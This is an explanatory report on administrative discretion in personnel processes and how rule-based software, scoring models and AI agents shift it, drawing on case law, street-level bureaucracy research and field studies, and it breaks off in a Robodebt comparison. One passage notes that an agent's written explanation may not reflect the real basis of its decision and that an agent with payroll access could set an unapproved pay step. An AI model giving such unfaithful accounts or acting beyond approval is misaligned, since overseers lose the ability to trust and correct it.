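# What happens to administrative discretion when AI agents run personnel processes

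## Discretion, rules and AI agents in personnel work

Administrative discretion is the authority to choose among lawful outcomes by judging the individual case. A manager who can decide whether to extend a new employee's deadline has some discretion, but a payroll clerk who multiplies hours by a fixed rate has none. Employers need discretion in personnel processes, the procedures by which they hire, onboard, pay, assess, promote, discipline and dismiss people, because they write their rules in advance and cannot foresee every case.

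Machines have long applied some personnel rules. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, a chapter on that country's automation law, date the first automated personnel routines in its public administration to the 1960s. Those programs handled routine work in bulk. An AI agent, meaning a system built on a language model that reads records, chooses steps and acts through software tools, can also open the letter attached to a late form, look up the policy on late forms, write to the employee and change her pay record. The old argument about how much discretion officials should have now includes the questions of who judges a case that an agent handles, and who finds out if the agent handles every such case in the same wrong way.

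### What counts as discretion

The Council of Europe's *Recommendation No. R (80) 2* (1980) defines a discretionary power as one that leaves an authority some latitude to choose the most appropriate of "several legally admissible decisions", and this definition is still useful.

Statutes and staff handbooks seldom use the word "discretion". *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide from the Commonwealth Ombudsman, the Australian office that handles complaints about federal agencies, lists signs that a decision is discretionary: a range of options, the word "may", a broad standard such as "fit and proper person", or a requirement that the decision-maker be satisfied of something before acting. The Ombudsman explains that the facts alone do not settle such decisions, because the decision-maker must also decide how much weight to give each fact. In a rule-bound decision, only one outcome is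 lawful once someone has established the facts.

People use "discretion" loosely for several other things, including fact-finding. Whether a new employee worked six years for her last employer has one true answer, even if an officer has to weigh poor evidence to reach it. Lawyers sometimes call this discretion, and Schneider (1992), in *Discretion and Rules*, a law professor's survey of the subject, counts judges' leeway in finding facts as a form of it. But an officer who gets the six years wrong has made a mistake rather than chosen a less suitable lawful outcome.

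Interpreting a vague term is harder to separate from discretion. Covilla (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Discretion*, imagines a health inspector who finds rotten fruit in a shop and may close the shop, fine the owner or publicise the finding in the local newspaper. Before choosing a sanction, the inspector has to decide whether the fruit counts as "rotten", a word the regulation doesn't define. Covilla finds discretion in both decisions. German lawyers distinguish the two more sharply, recognising wide discretion over consequences but only a narrow margin for judging whether a vague condition applies.

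The German distinction is more useful for personnel work. An officer interprets when she decides whether two years in a hospital kitchen are "relevant experience" for a school cook. If the handbook provides that relevant experience "may" earn an extra pay step, she exercises discretion when she decides whether to give it. But both decisions call for judgment and are hard to code, which is why Australian drafters treat them together. OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), advice from the office that drafts Australia's federal bills, lists both the power to grant a licence and a finding that somebody made "reasonable efforts" among the decisions that need care before anyone automates them.

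Officials also sometimes disregard rules. Schneider cites field observers who watched American police release roughly half of the people they suspected of crimes, and who found officers choosing freely even where procedure in principle bound them tightly. Social scientists study all of this as discretion, which fairly describes the officials' power but not their authority. An HR officer who back-dates a form has chosen an outcome the law does not allow, even if her reason is kind.

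An exception is a justified departure from a rule in a case the rule fits badly, and it differs from disregard because somebody has the authority to make it. Schneider lists four causes of a bad fit: drafters fail to foresee a situation, two rules conflict, a rule applied to the letter defeats its own purpose or causes an injustice, or circumstances vary too much for any workable rule. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) repeats an old point from the study of bureaucracy, that nobody can write instructions for every kind of case officials meet.

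Exceptions have drawbacks too. A deadline that officials bend on request stops being predictable, and employees who know to ask do better than employees who don't. Schneider quotes the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer as saying that anyone who decides by rule has to tolerate some wrong results. An employer who refuses nearly every late form may therefore be acting reasonably.

### The duty to use a discretion

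A public official who has a statutory discretion must exercise it. She acts unlawfully if she applies a fixed rule or adopts another person's decision without judging the case herself. Lawyers call this fettering a discretion.

The leading English case on whether an authority with discretion may follow a rule is *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology* (1970), decided by the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court. An Act of 1966 allowed but did not require the Board of Trade to pay grants toward new industrial plant. British Oxygen spent over £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each, and the Board refused a grant because its policy was to pay nothing for items under £25. The company argued that an authority with discretion has no right to bind itself with a rule. Lord Reid disagreed. He said an authority that has dealt with many similar applications will almost certainly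 have developed a policy precise enough to call a rule. The authority may apply that rule if it will listen to "anyone with something new to say", but it must not "refuse to listen at all". The House of Lords upheld the £25 rule because the officials had carefully considered everything the company put to them.

This modest test leaves room for very firm rules. A public employer with a thirty-day deadline can reject most late forms, but it runs into legal trouble if nobody there could have accepted one. Lord Reid also made clear that listening does not require an oral hearing, so reading a letter can be enough. It is not yet settled whether a machine could do the reading. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, the courts have given no definitive guidance on whether a person must exercise every discretion personally, and agencies should get independent legal advice before they automate one.

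Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedures Act permits a fully automated decision only where a legal provision authorises it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation, the German term for leeway in judging a vague condition. On Covilla's reading, Spain, the EU and the United States have no such general ban. He favours using AI where discretion depends on correlations and predictions, such as assigning transport staff according to their hours and the system's needs. Australia's Administrative Review Council took the opposite view in 2004. It said that systems that make decisions, as opposed to helping a person make them, generally suit only the non-discretionary parts, because automating something as complex as discretion can easily fetter it. Covilla's staffing example is an easy case. Deciding whether to forgive a late form or keep a struggling probationer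 is harder because it is only partly a matter of prediction.

The doctrine governs public powers. A private employer is bound mainly by contract, employment and discrimination law, so removing discretion from its HR department is more often bad management than illegal.

### Onboarding, leave and probation, step by step

Most personnel processes include both rule-bound steps and steps that require judgment, often one right after the other. The table shows three processes as a mid-sized public employer might run them. Employers differ in which steps they fix by rule and which they leave to judgment.

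| Process | Step | What kind of step |
|---|---|---|
| Onboarding | Open email and payroll accounts | Rule-bound |
| | Check right to work | Rule-bound, once someone has established that the papers are genuine |
| | Credit earlier service toward pay | Rule-bound if a table converts years to steps; interpretation if the service must be "relevant" |
| | Set a pay step above the table | Judgment |
| | Waive a missed document deadline | Judgment, if anyone has the power to waive |
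| | Grant an accommodation for a disability | Judgment, within a legal duty |
| Leave | Calculate the balance | Rule-bound |
| | Decide whether the aunt who raised an employee is "immediate family" | Interpretation |
| | Approve dates when three colleagues are already away | Judgment |
| | Advance leave the employee has not yet earned | Judgment |
| Probation | Calculate the end date | Rule-bound |
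| | Assess performance and conduct | Judgment |
| | Keep or dismiss | Judgment |
| | Tell payroll | Rule-bound |

Disability law in many countries obliges employers to make reasonable adjustments, so a manager can't simply decline a request for accommodation. She still judges what is reasonable for the job and the person, and chooses which of several workable adjustments to offer.

Probation shows how closely rule-bound and discretionary steps can be linked. US federal probationary periods generally last one or two years, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. In April 2025 guidance, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM, 2025), which oversees federal personnel policy, told agencies to have a designated official meet each probationer at least 60 days before the period ends, where practicable, and decide within the last 30 days whether to finalise the appointment. To keep the person,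 the agency must certify in writing that continued employment advances the public interest. The criteria are broad and cover performance and conduct, the agency's needs and interests, organisational goals, and the efficiency of the service. In August, OPM (2025) repeated that the final decision is at the agency's discretion.

Rules therefore set the timing of certification but leave the judgment about as open as any in personnel law. An employee who isn't certified loses the job, so an agency can dismiss someone by forgetting to certify them. According to FEDweek, a news service for federal employees, if administrative error caused the lapse, the agency's head may petition OPM's director within 30 days of the termination to reinstate the employee. OPM's *Streamlining Probationary and Trial Period Appeals* (2026), a rule in force since September 2, 2026, covers failures to certify as well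 as ordinary terminations.

### Fixed-rule software, scoring models and agents

*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts the systems that governments call AI into five types. For personnel decisions, it is enough to start with fixed-rule software, scoring models and AI agents. These differ most in where people make the choices.

With fixed-rule software, people write every rule into code, so policy staff and programmers make the choices in advance. They decide, for example, what counts as late, what happens to a blank field, and whether the program has a branch for unusual circumstances. Scholars describe this as a move of discretion from front-line officials to the people who design the system. An auditor can in principle read all the code, but thousands of interacting rules are too many for most auditors to follow. Readable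 code can also produce unfair results. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a benefits rule that rejects anyone with more than six months' continuous unemployment. The rule may exclude women who took maternity leave, even though sex is not a criterion in the code.

A scoring model learns from past cases how to turn a person's record into a number or a rank. Choices enter through the training data, the outcome that developers pick for the model to predict, and the cut-off at which a manager acts. Amazon trained a résumé screener on ten years of résumés, and it came to penalise applications that alluded to women's colleges or women's sports. No programmer wrote that rule, and Amazon scrapped the system. Other models are easier to inspect. Officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, score families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect, using a regression whose coefficients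 auditors can read. Someone still has to decide what a score of 14 leads to.

An AI agent works toward a goal over many steps. Developers usually build one by connecting a general-purpose language model to software tools, which divides the choices among several parties. The company that trains the model shapes how it handles an ambiguous sentence. The employer writes instructions, typically in ordinary prose that is vague in the same ways as statutes. Tool permissions determine which outcomes the agent can bring about. An agent with no tool for extending a deadline cannot extend one, even if the handbook allows it, while an agent with write access to payroll can set a pay step that no one has approved. A handover rule determines which cases go to a person, such as all late documents, any change worth more than $1,000, or only the files that the model marks as uncertain. The agent makes the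 remaining choices as it runs, such as which records to open and whether to write to the employee before acting.

Because so much happens during the run, Rystrøm and colleagues argue that checking finished outputs is not enough, and that overseers need to monitor an agent as it works and be able to interrupt it. They also warn that a language model's explanation may not reflect the actual basis of its output. This is a problem for a duty of individual consideration, because the memo on file can read like a careful weighing of the case when no such weighing produced the result.

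### A document that arrives four days late

In an invented case, a city hires a records technician with six years' service elsewhere. Its pay rules put her on step 4 of a ten-step scale if she proves that service within 30 days of starting, and on step 1 if she doesn't. Her former employer has closed its office and sent its files to a storage firm, and the proof reaches the city on day 34. Step 1 pays $52,000 and each further step pays 3 percent more, so missing the deadline costs her about $4,800 in the first year. She climbs one step a year either way, so she earns less for nine years and loses roughly $42,800 in all. The pay rules also say that an HR officer "may accept late proof for good cause".

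An HR officer can phone the storage firm to confirm that the document is genuine, accept it and record why. She can also lawfully refuse it if she has considered the case and has a relevant reason. For example, the technician may have known in her first week that the office had closed and told nobody, or the city may have turned down two people in the same position last spring. The Council of Europe principles call for both consistent use of guidelines and attention to the particular case, and these can conflict. The officer would be fettering her discretion if she replied that a deadline is a deadline and filed the letter unread. She also can't change the date stamp to day 30, even though the technician would end up on the same step as with a proper waiver. If the "may accept" sentence were removed from the pay rules, the decision would be rule-bound, and the officer's only proper course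 would be to ask somebody with authority over the rules to change them.

Fixed-rule software compares two numbers. Because thirty-four is more than thirty, it writes step 1 into the payroll record and sends a notice, without opening the attachment that explains about the closed office. If the designers anticipated such cases, the program holds late proofs for an officer, who keeps her full discretion. If they didn't, the "may accept" sentence stays in the pay rules but has no effect on anyone's pay. No one decides against the technician, because the process has no point at which a person could grant an exception. A scoring model would add little unless the city trained it on past waivers to estimate how an officer would have ruled, and then it would repeat whatever habits those officers had.

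An agent has the widest range of possible actions. It can read the attachment and check the closure against public records. It can then set step 1 anyway, accept the proof and set step 4, leave her pay alone and send an officer a summary, or ask the technician for more evidence. A well-configured agent might have flagged the missing proof on day 20, which would have avoided the problem. An agent can also make errors that the simple program cannot, such as mistaking the date printed on the document for the date it arrived, or accepting a forged closure notice.

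Which of these happens depends on settings the technician never sees. If the agent is told to apply document deadlines strictly, she probably gets step 1. If it is told to use good sense about minor delays, she may get step 4, and then it is legally unclear who exercised the officer's discretion, or whether anybody did. If the handover rule covers late documents, the officer receives the case with a draft recommendation attached. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer warn that civil servants who get an algorithm's recommendation may stop using their own discretion and accept the output uncritically, a tendency called automation bias. An officer who approves forty such drafts in a morning has probably not judged each case herself.

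### Scattered and systematic error

Suppose that 60 of the city's new employees in one year send their proof late for a good reason, and that ten officers handle six files each. Two of the officers never open attachments, so twelve people are placed on step 1 without anyone considering their reasons. These errors are scattered, because they depend on which officer picked up the file. That also makes them discoverable, since two colleagues with the same reason and different pay will eventually talk and discover the difference.

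If the date-comparing program handles all 60 files, all 60 people land on step 1. This is a systematic error, the same mistake in every case of a certain kind, so no one can point to a colleague who was treated better. Each file shows an accurate date and a correctly applied deadline, and a reviewer who opens any one of them will see nothing odd. Speed makes the problem worse, and OPC lists "a large volume of inaccurate decisions made in a short period" among the risks of automation. Under the US probation rules, people could lose their jobs through the same pattern. If a tracking system computed the wrong end date for everyone who changed posts midway, the agency would fail to issue the certificate in time for all of them, and the 30 days for a petition would run from each termination even if no one had yet found the fault.

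People working by hand can also make systematic errors, for example when a supervisor has taught the whole office to ignore attachments. One advantage of uniformity is that errors are easier to repair. Once somebody finds the fault in the program, one correction fixes it for everyone, and a single query lists the 60 people to compensate. Finding the twelve people affected by scattered errors means reopening every file.

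Agents produce both sorts of error. A language model can give different outputs for the same file on different runs, so some of its mistakes scatter. But every run shares the same training, instructions and permissions, and a bias in any of these will affect the whole caseload. Schmitz and Bryson take up a related worry, which goes back to the political theorist Bernardo Zacka: public services stay steady partly because officials differ in their moral dispositions and correct one another, and wide use of identically disposed systems would reduce that variety. In the city's HR office, the correction might have come from one stubborn officer who kept opening attachments and asked why so many late proofs mentioned closed offices. After an agent replaces the ten officers, someone has to look for that pattern deliberately.

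## What caseworkers and hiring managers do with discretion

Some officers in the city's HR office open attachments and some never do, and each decides part of a new employee's pay. Scholars have studied officials with this kind of discretion for decades, mostly in welfare offices, police forces and schools, and much less in personnel departments. Their studies provide a human baseline for the jobs that AI agents may take over, though none of the findings below comes from an agent doing personnel work.

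### Why front-line staff make policy

The term "street-level bureaucrat" comes from *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), by the American political scientist Michael Lipsky. The book is about teachers, police officers, welfare workers, judges and other public employees who deal directly with citizens and have wide discretion over how to treat them. Lipsky argued that these employees make policy in two ways. Each decides what the person in front of them gets, and all their decisions together are what the agency does. If most of the city's HR officers reject late proofs unread, the city has a policy of rejecting late proofs, though its pay rules allow them for good cause.

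Writing more rules doesn't necessarily reduce discretion. American welfare regulations in the 1970s were so extensive and changed so often that clerks could follow only the basic ones and had to choose among the rest. In 1980, Lipsky doubted that anyone could remove discretion from such jobs. He argued that some situations are too complicated to reduce to a programmed format, and that the public wants some decisions, such as criminal sentences, to respond to the person's circumstances. He wrote that "we are not prepared as a society to abandon decisions about people" to machines. He added that discretion helps staff respect themselves and leads clients to believe that the worker holds the key to their well-being.

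He was critical of how officials used this freedom, and he put most of the blame on workload. An official could probably be flexible and attentive with any one client, but would run out of time doing that for everybody. Staff therefore ration their attention, usually by making people wait or by inconveniencing or embarrassing them. In one legal aid programme, about 40 percent of eligible clients who got an appointment for the following week didn't keep it. Boston housing inspectors could drop a complaint after three visits on which nobody was home, and they made that more likely by not arriving on time for appointments.

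On this account, skipping attachments helps officers get through their cases, so those who never open them aren't necessarily lazy. A fixed answer also gives them a respectable reason not to listen.

Stereotypes enter the work in much the same way. Staff who can't study everyone sort people into types. Lipsky thought the need to simplify came first, and staff then took their categories from the prejudices of the wider society. The sorting also seems to confirm itself. Police who watch young black people more closely arrest more of them, and the arrests then seem to justify the watching. An official who remembers one client's lie treats it as evidence about the next client. Lipsky expected training against bias to work best where it solved the workload problem that the bias helped staff manage.

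Staff bend rules in clients' favour too. US veterans' hospitals could once treat outpatients only if they needed tests before an expected admission. Doctors seem to have put patients they never meant to admit on the pre-admission list. When the hospitals began to allow outpatient care, the list at one of them fell from 122 patients to 73 in five months, and 51 patients moved straight from it to the new programme. The doctors had no authority to list patients they didn't plan to admit, so they were disregarding the rule rather than making an exception to it. But software that applied the rule exactly would have turned those patients away, and the hospital would have lost a sign that the rule was bad.

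Lipsky built his theory from observation and other people's field studies, so it explains how rationing works but doesn't measure how common it is. It also focuses on the bottom of the hierarchy. *Street-Level Bureaucracy, Management and the Corrupted World of Service*, a qualitative study, argues that senior managers also have significant discretion and help create the confused policies and resource shortages that front-line staff must cope with.

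Lipsky's theory fits HR officers imperfectly. The clients he describes seldom meet one another and can't go elsewhere, while employees see each other at work, compare payslips and may have a union. An HR officer who rations services badly is therefore more likely than a welfare clerk to face complaints.

### When designers take over the choices

Before the mid-1960s, the officials who awarded student grants in the Netherlands had almost complete discretion. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts and phoned students to ask how they were getting on. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. Sometimes the head of the department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone with a car could pay for his own education.

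*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how computers changed the work of this office. At first they stored records and printed letters. Printed letters required fixed categories of decision, which in turn required fixed questions, so automating one step forced the office to standardise the steps before it. By the early 1980s officers could do little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. After a new Student Finance Act in 1986, clerks typed in forms and the computer decided, and a person assessed an application only if the student objected. By the end of the 1990s applicants were entering their own data, and the clerks who typed in forms were disappearing as well.

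Bovens and Zouridis call the three stages street-level, screen-level and system-level bureaucracy. In a system-level bureaucracy the influential people are software designers, legal staff and IT experts, who decide what a vague term will mean in code and which databases to connect. Their choices are policy in Lipsky's sense, but they make each one once, for everybody. The designers of the student finance system coded the rules on travel expenses using an interpretation that an administrative court later rejected, and the error affected every student whose grant depended on that rule.

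Discretion over Dutch speeding fines declined more abruptly. Until 1990 a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a public prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver showed that a road sign had been missing. Since then cameras have photographed number plates and a central agency has sent out fixed fines. By 2002 a missing sign no longer lowered the fine.

Bovens and Zouridis thought that citizens benefited from automation, partly because a computer doesn't check whether an applicant came by car. They cite research by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson, who found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems supported the whole decision. Most errors occurred where the system supported only part of it, because civil servants then relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis therefore suggested that the screen-level office might be the worst of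 the three arrangements. An HR officer who routinely approves an agent's draft decisions works in a screen-level office.

They also saw a new sort of arbitrariness. A system that cannot take a relevant circumstance into account is arbitrary, just as an official who favours his friends is. Their remedies included hardship clauses, which let people raise facts that the algorithm left out.

Bovens and Zouridis limited their argument to offices that process thousands of cases under if-then laws, and they left open whether it would extend to teaching, nursing or policing. By that test, leave balances and pay tables could have been automated long ago, but probation decisions could not. The Dutch grants office had to sort students' circumstances into categories because its computers could process nothing else. Language models make the boundary less firm because an agent can read a letter, so an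 employer can automate a judgment without first working out a rule for it. The agent can take more of a person's circumstances into account, but the employer may never explicitly decide how those circumstances should count.

### Whether technology removes discretion

Tony Evans and John Harris, writing about British social work in 2004, thought claims that front-line staff had lost their discretion were exaggerated. They argued that more rules can produce more discretion, because somebody has to decide which rule applies, as Lipsky's welfare clerks did. Aurélien Buffat later divided the literature into a curtailment thesis, that computers take choices away from staff, and an enablement thesis, that technology is one influence among several and can give both staff and citizens new resources.

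Busch and Henriksen (2018), in *Digital Discretion*, reviewed 44 peer-reviewed articles from 1998 to January 2017 and concluded that the scope of street-level work was shrinking. In their view, software that influences or replaces officials' judgment can strengthen ethical and democratic values while weakening professional and relational ones. The effect depended partly on how professionalised the staff were. But in *The Role of Contextual Factors in the Influence of ICT*, Busch studied a single court and found that technology had no uniform effect on discretion there. Paraciani and Rizza (2025) describe front-line workers who could use a new digital tool to learn more about the people they assessed, but who used it only in part and preferred their traditional dealings with clients.

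Some of this disagreement comes from treating software and law as one cause. In both Dutch cases, the legislature changed the law as the work was automated. The 1986 Act set out the assessment of student grants in detail, and the 1990 traffic reform removed the power to lower a fine for a missing sign. Those officials would have lost most of their discretion even without computers. Where staff keep their legal powers, as the workers in Paraciani and Rizza's study appear to have done, they can work around the software. The city's date-comparing program is a different case, because the officers lost discretion in a way that the pay rules don't show.

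In 2019 Matthew Young, Justin Bullock and Jesse Lecy introduced the term "artificial discretion" for the use of AI on tasks that require non-trivial decisions, whether it assists an official or replaces her. They expected it to cut costs, handle more cases and sometimes improve quality, but worried seriously about equity, manageability and political feasibility. The term helps compare how well people and machines do a task, but it doesn't settle whether a machine can hold the legal authority to choose, the question that matters for fettering. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, an early study bearing on quality, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) found that language tools at a large Canadian child welfare agency could signal a family's progress toward set goals but missed the courses of events that call for a social worker's judgment.

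### Placing homeless households in St. Louis

Whether the loss of human discretion matters depends on how well people used it. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2023) studied this in *Discretionary Trees*, using records that 75 housing agencies in St. Louis, Missouri, kept between 2007 and 2014. Without a formula to follow, caseworkers assigned households seeking help for the first time to one of four services. The analysis concentrates on emergency shelter and transitional housing. Transitional housing is scarcer and more intensive, and it generally does more to keep people from becoming homeless again.

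The researchers trained a short decision tree, with at most four yes-or-no questions, to predict each placement from 34 facts about the household. The tree represents the rule of thumb a busy caseworker might use. One branch predicted transitional housing for households headed by a man with an income of about $667 or less if the household had called the homelessness hotline before or the man was under 23. The researchers then counted a placement as discretionary if it differed from the tree's prediction. Of 12,546 placements, 3,065 (24 percent) were discretionary by this measure.

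In 688 of those cases the tree predicted shelter and the caseworker gave the household transitional housing, and in 749 the reverse happened. Pokharel and colleagues judged whether these departures helped by using an earlier model's estimates of each household's chance of becoming homeless again after each service. For example, if a family's chance is 40 percent after shelter and 30 percent after transitional housing, the benefit of transitional housing is ten percentage points. They compared the average benefit in each group with the averages of 1,000 random groups of the same size, drawn from all households with the same predicted placement.

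The 688 upgraded households stood to gain clearly more from transitional housing than the random groups did. The 749 downgraded households did not stand to lose noticeably more than the random groups, since their average benefit fell at the 34th percentile. Caseworkers had no access to these estimates, so they seem to have used experience to identify many of the people the better service would help. Both groups also scored lower on a measure of vulnerability than chance would predict, which means caseworkers usually stuck to the standard placement for the most vulnerable households.

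This is the best evidence here for people who value individual judgment, but it depends on what counts as a departure. Caseworkers never saw the tree and no formula bound them, so all 12,546 placements were discretionary in the legal sense. The 3,065 departures are the placements that the tree's four questions get wrong. A more complex model predicted placements much better. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored about 0.94 for both services, while the short tree scored 0.87 for transitional housing and 0.76 for shelter. Many of the departures therefore followed patterns that the short tree missed.

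This consistency shows that caseworkers weren't choosing at random. Pokharel and colleagues take it as reassurance that they weren't acting arbitrarily either, but a prejudice that most caseworkers shared would be just as predictable. The short decision trees divided households by the sex of the person heading them and tended to favour men for transitional housing. The researchers suggest that men may have had more addiction, disability or mental illness. Lipsky's account of stereotyping would also fit this pattern, and predictability alone can't show which explanation is right.

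### Rationing exceptions

Caseworkers can't freely depart from the usual decision, because beds run out and supervisors start to question a caseworker who does so too often. A follow-up paper, *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026), treats this as a problem of allocating a limited budget over time.

In their model a caseworker faces a fixed number of periods and may override the default only a fixed number of times. In each period two households compete for one place. The default gives it to the worse-off household, and an override gives it to the other one. If the worse-off household would also benefit more, there is no reason to override. Otherwise the gain from an override, written Δ, is the difference between the two households' improvements. With τ periods left, counting the current one, and k overrides in hand, the caseworker does best by overriding whenever

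Δ ≥ V(τ − 1, k) − V(τ − 1, k − 1)

where V is the total welfare she can expect from a given position. The right-hand side is the value of having one more override available later, so the rule tells her to spend an override only on a case worth at least as much as the option she gives up.

Suppose an HR officer has one waiver left and two days in which to use it. Each day there is a 50 percent chance that a deserving case comes up, and a waiver for a deserving case is worth $1,000 on average. Saving the waiver for tomorrow is therefore worth $500, so she should use it today on any case worth at least that much. If every deserving case is worth exactly $1,000, she will use the waiver on the first one she sees, and there is a 50 percent chance that she uses it today. If instead nine deserving cases in ten are worth $200 and the tenth is worth $8,200, the average is still $1,000, but she should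 not use the waiver on a $200 case today, and the chance that she uses it today falls to 5 percent.

She would make the same decisions if all these sums were a hundred times larger. Pokharel and colleagues prove more generally that, for a broad class of distributions, how often the best caseworker overrides depends on the shape of the distribution of gains, not on their size. An officer who turns down most of the deserving requests early in the year may therefore be rationing sensibly.

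However, the people she turns down can reasonably complain that the outcome depended on how many waivers she had left and not only on their own cases. A public employer that set such a quota would also risk fettering its officers' discretion.

The researchers compared the model with St. Louis records from 2008 to 2014 and found that caseworkers' deviations from its predictions did vary with capacity. A rise of one standard deviation in the number of households leaving transitional housing over the previous week, about 4.4 households, was associated with 19 percent lower odds that a caseworker would downgrade someone to shelter. A rise of one standard deviation in the number leaving shelter, about 5.7 households, was associated with 16 percent higher odds. The odds that a caseworker would deviate from the predicted placement were 24 percent higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and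 41 percent lower in December than in October, when the federal fiscal year begins.

Pokharel and colleagues note that the capacity pattern would also fit any theory in which scarcity shapes discretion, including Lipsky's. The Monday pattern might equally come from caseworkers using discretion freely early in the week or from harder cases building up over the weekend. St. Louis caseworkers also had no stated number of overrides, because there was no official default to override.

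An AI agent doesn't face a caseworker's backlog, but its employer can recreate this rationing, deliberately or not, by setting a fixed budget for waivers of late proof or limiting how many cases the agent may send to a person each day.

### Hiring managers who overrule a test

The strongest field evidence from a personnel process favours the other side. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015; journal version 2018) studied 15 firms that hired for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms adopted an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red according to how well people with similar answers had done in the job. Managers saw the rating and could hire against it.

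Staff turnover was the firms' main problem. The median worker left after 99 days, having spent the first weeks in paid training, so the researchers judged hires by how long they stayed. Locations adopted the test at different times, which let the researchers compare people hired before and after it was introduced. They found that testing lengthened stays by about 25 percent.

Hoffman and colleagues then asked what happened when managers overruled the test. Their data covered about 91,000 people whom 445 managers had hired after testing began. A manager overruled the test by hiring a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red one while a yellow or green one did. The researchers call this an "exception," but they don't mean that it was justified. For each group of applicants, they divided the number of overrulings by the largest number possible, given who had applied and how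 many jobs were open. This rate averaged 22 percent.

Managers may overrule a test because they know something it misses, or because they are biased or mistaken. Hoffman and colleagues model both possibilities and derive a way to tell them apart. If managers overruled the test only when they knew better, those who did so most would make the best hires. If those managers made worse hires instead, bias or error must explain some of their decisions to overrule.

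Managers who more often overruled the hiring test made worse hires. Among managers at the same location, an overruling rate one standard deviation higher was associated with hires staying 6 to 7 percent less time, or about a week less for the median worker. The test also helped less where managers often overruled it. It lengthened stays by about a quarter at locations with an average overruling rate, but by only about 9 percent at locations one standard deviation above average.

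The researchers also had data on output per hour for about 62,000 workers. They found no sign that managers who often overruled were hiring more productive people in return for shorter stays, though these estimates were imprecise.

The largest gap in the data is that the researchers saw hires but not job offers. If a manager offered the job to every green applicant and they all declined, the manager would appear to have overruled the test. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely, and the result held.

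The jobs were also simple and solitary, and the HR managers generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues cite other research in which managers' judgment helped in high-skilled work. They also warn that removing discretion could demoralise managers and would be a mistake for those who have useful private knowledge. The finding is an average over thousands of decisions, and some of the overrulings were surely right even in these firms.

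### When departures help

The caseworkers' departures look good and the managers' look bad, but the two studies measured departures from different baselines. The St. Louis tree summarised what caseworkers usually did, while the hiring test was a forecast built from the records of earlier workers. A manager who overruled the test was replacing a fairly good prediction with his own judgment, often based on an interview. Hoffman and colleagues cite psychological research in which interviewers overestimate how well they can read candidates.

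Deciding on a late proof of service is not much like either situation. An officer can check that the former employer closed its office, which the deadline rule doesn't account for, and the hiring study gives little reason to stop her from considering it. The study is more relevant to probation, where a manager has to predict how somebody will perform, although by then the manager has usually watched the person work for a year or more.

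The girl who could sew and the hiring managers' worse results support consistency, while the missing road sign and the 688 upgraded households support individual judgment. Lipsky expected reformers to keep alternating between the two. His example was programmed learning materials, which schools brought in to free teachers for students who needed more help, and which critics later said deprived students of teachers' feedback. For a personnel process, it is more useful to ask at each step whether the person deciding is likely to know something relevant that the rule or forecast leaves out, and whether she would find out if she were wrong.

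Field records are poor evidence on the second half of that question, because nobody observes what would have happened under a different decision. A family that did well after transitional housing might have done just as well after a stay in a shelter. The St. Louis model estimates the missing outcome by comparing households that look alike in the records. But if caseworkers tended to give transitional housing to people who seemed likely to do well anyway, and the records omit whatever gave caseworkers that impression, the model will overestimate how much the housing helped.

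Hoffman and colleagues had the same difficulty with applicants whom nobody hired. They partly addressed it by looking at green and yellow applicants whom a manager passed over and then hired in a later month. These people stayed 12 to 14 percent longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them. The passed-over green applicants stayed about 4 percent longer than the yellow ones hired ahead of them, but that estimate was too noisy to rely on. The comparison still leaves out everyone the firm never hired. An experiment that chose at random which managers may overrule the test could do better, and Hoffman and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run one.

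Dismissal at the end of probation is harder still to evaluate. An agency that dismisses a probationer never learns how she would have performed, so its records cover only the later work of the people it kept. A manager who dismisses many good employees can look as sound in those records as one who keeps them. If the agency tested an AI agent against the same records, it couldn't detect that mistake by the agent either.

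## Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

A person accused of hiding wages from a benefits office can usually prove what she earned if she still has her payslips, whereas an employee who loses her job at the end of probation can't prove how well she would have worked. False benefit debts should therefore come to light sooner than unfair dismissals, and in Australia they did. The government began sending automated notices in bulk in September 2016. By January 2017 the press was reporting many demonstrably wrong debts, but officials kept raising such debts for almost three more years.

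Commentators often cite Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal to argue that automation takes discretion away from officials. Neither case involved personnel decisions or AI agents. Robodebt used fixed-rule software, and the Dutch used a scoring model. But inquiries with legal powers later established who had decided what, which rarely happens after a mistake in an HR department. The Australian inquiry alone obtained 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses.

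### What Australian officers used to check

Australia's Department of Human Services paid social security benefits, and the Department of Social Services set the policy. People on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, and their payments fell as their earnings rose. Employers separately told the tax office what they had paid each person over the year. Human Services had compared the two sets of figures for years before Robodebt, according to the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), which came from a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes.

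In those years a mismatch was only a reason to look further. Officers took up about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest differences and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file and contacted the person to look for a simple explanation. If there was none, the officer required the employer to supply more specific payment records. Only then might the department claim money back. Officers spread a yearly total evenly over the fortnights only in limited circumstances, often because the person agreed that the result matched their earnings.

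Robodebt removed the officer's inquiry into what a person had earned. Hardly any of that work was discretion in the legal sense, because the officer's job was to establish a fact.

| Step | Before Robodebt | Under Robodebt |
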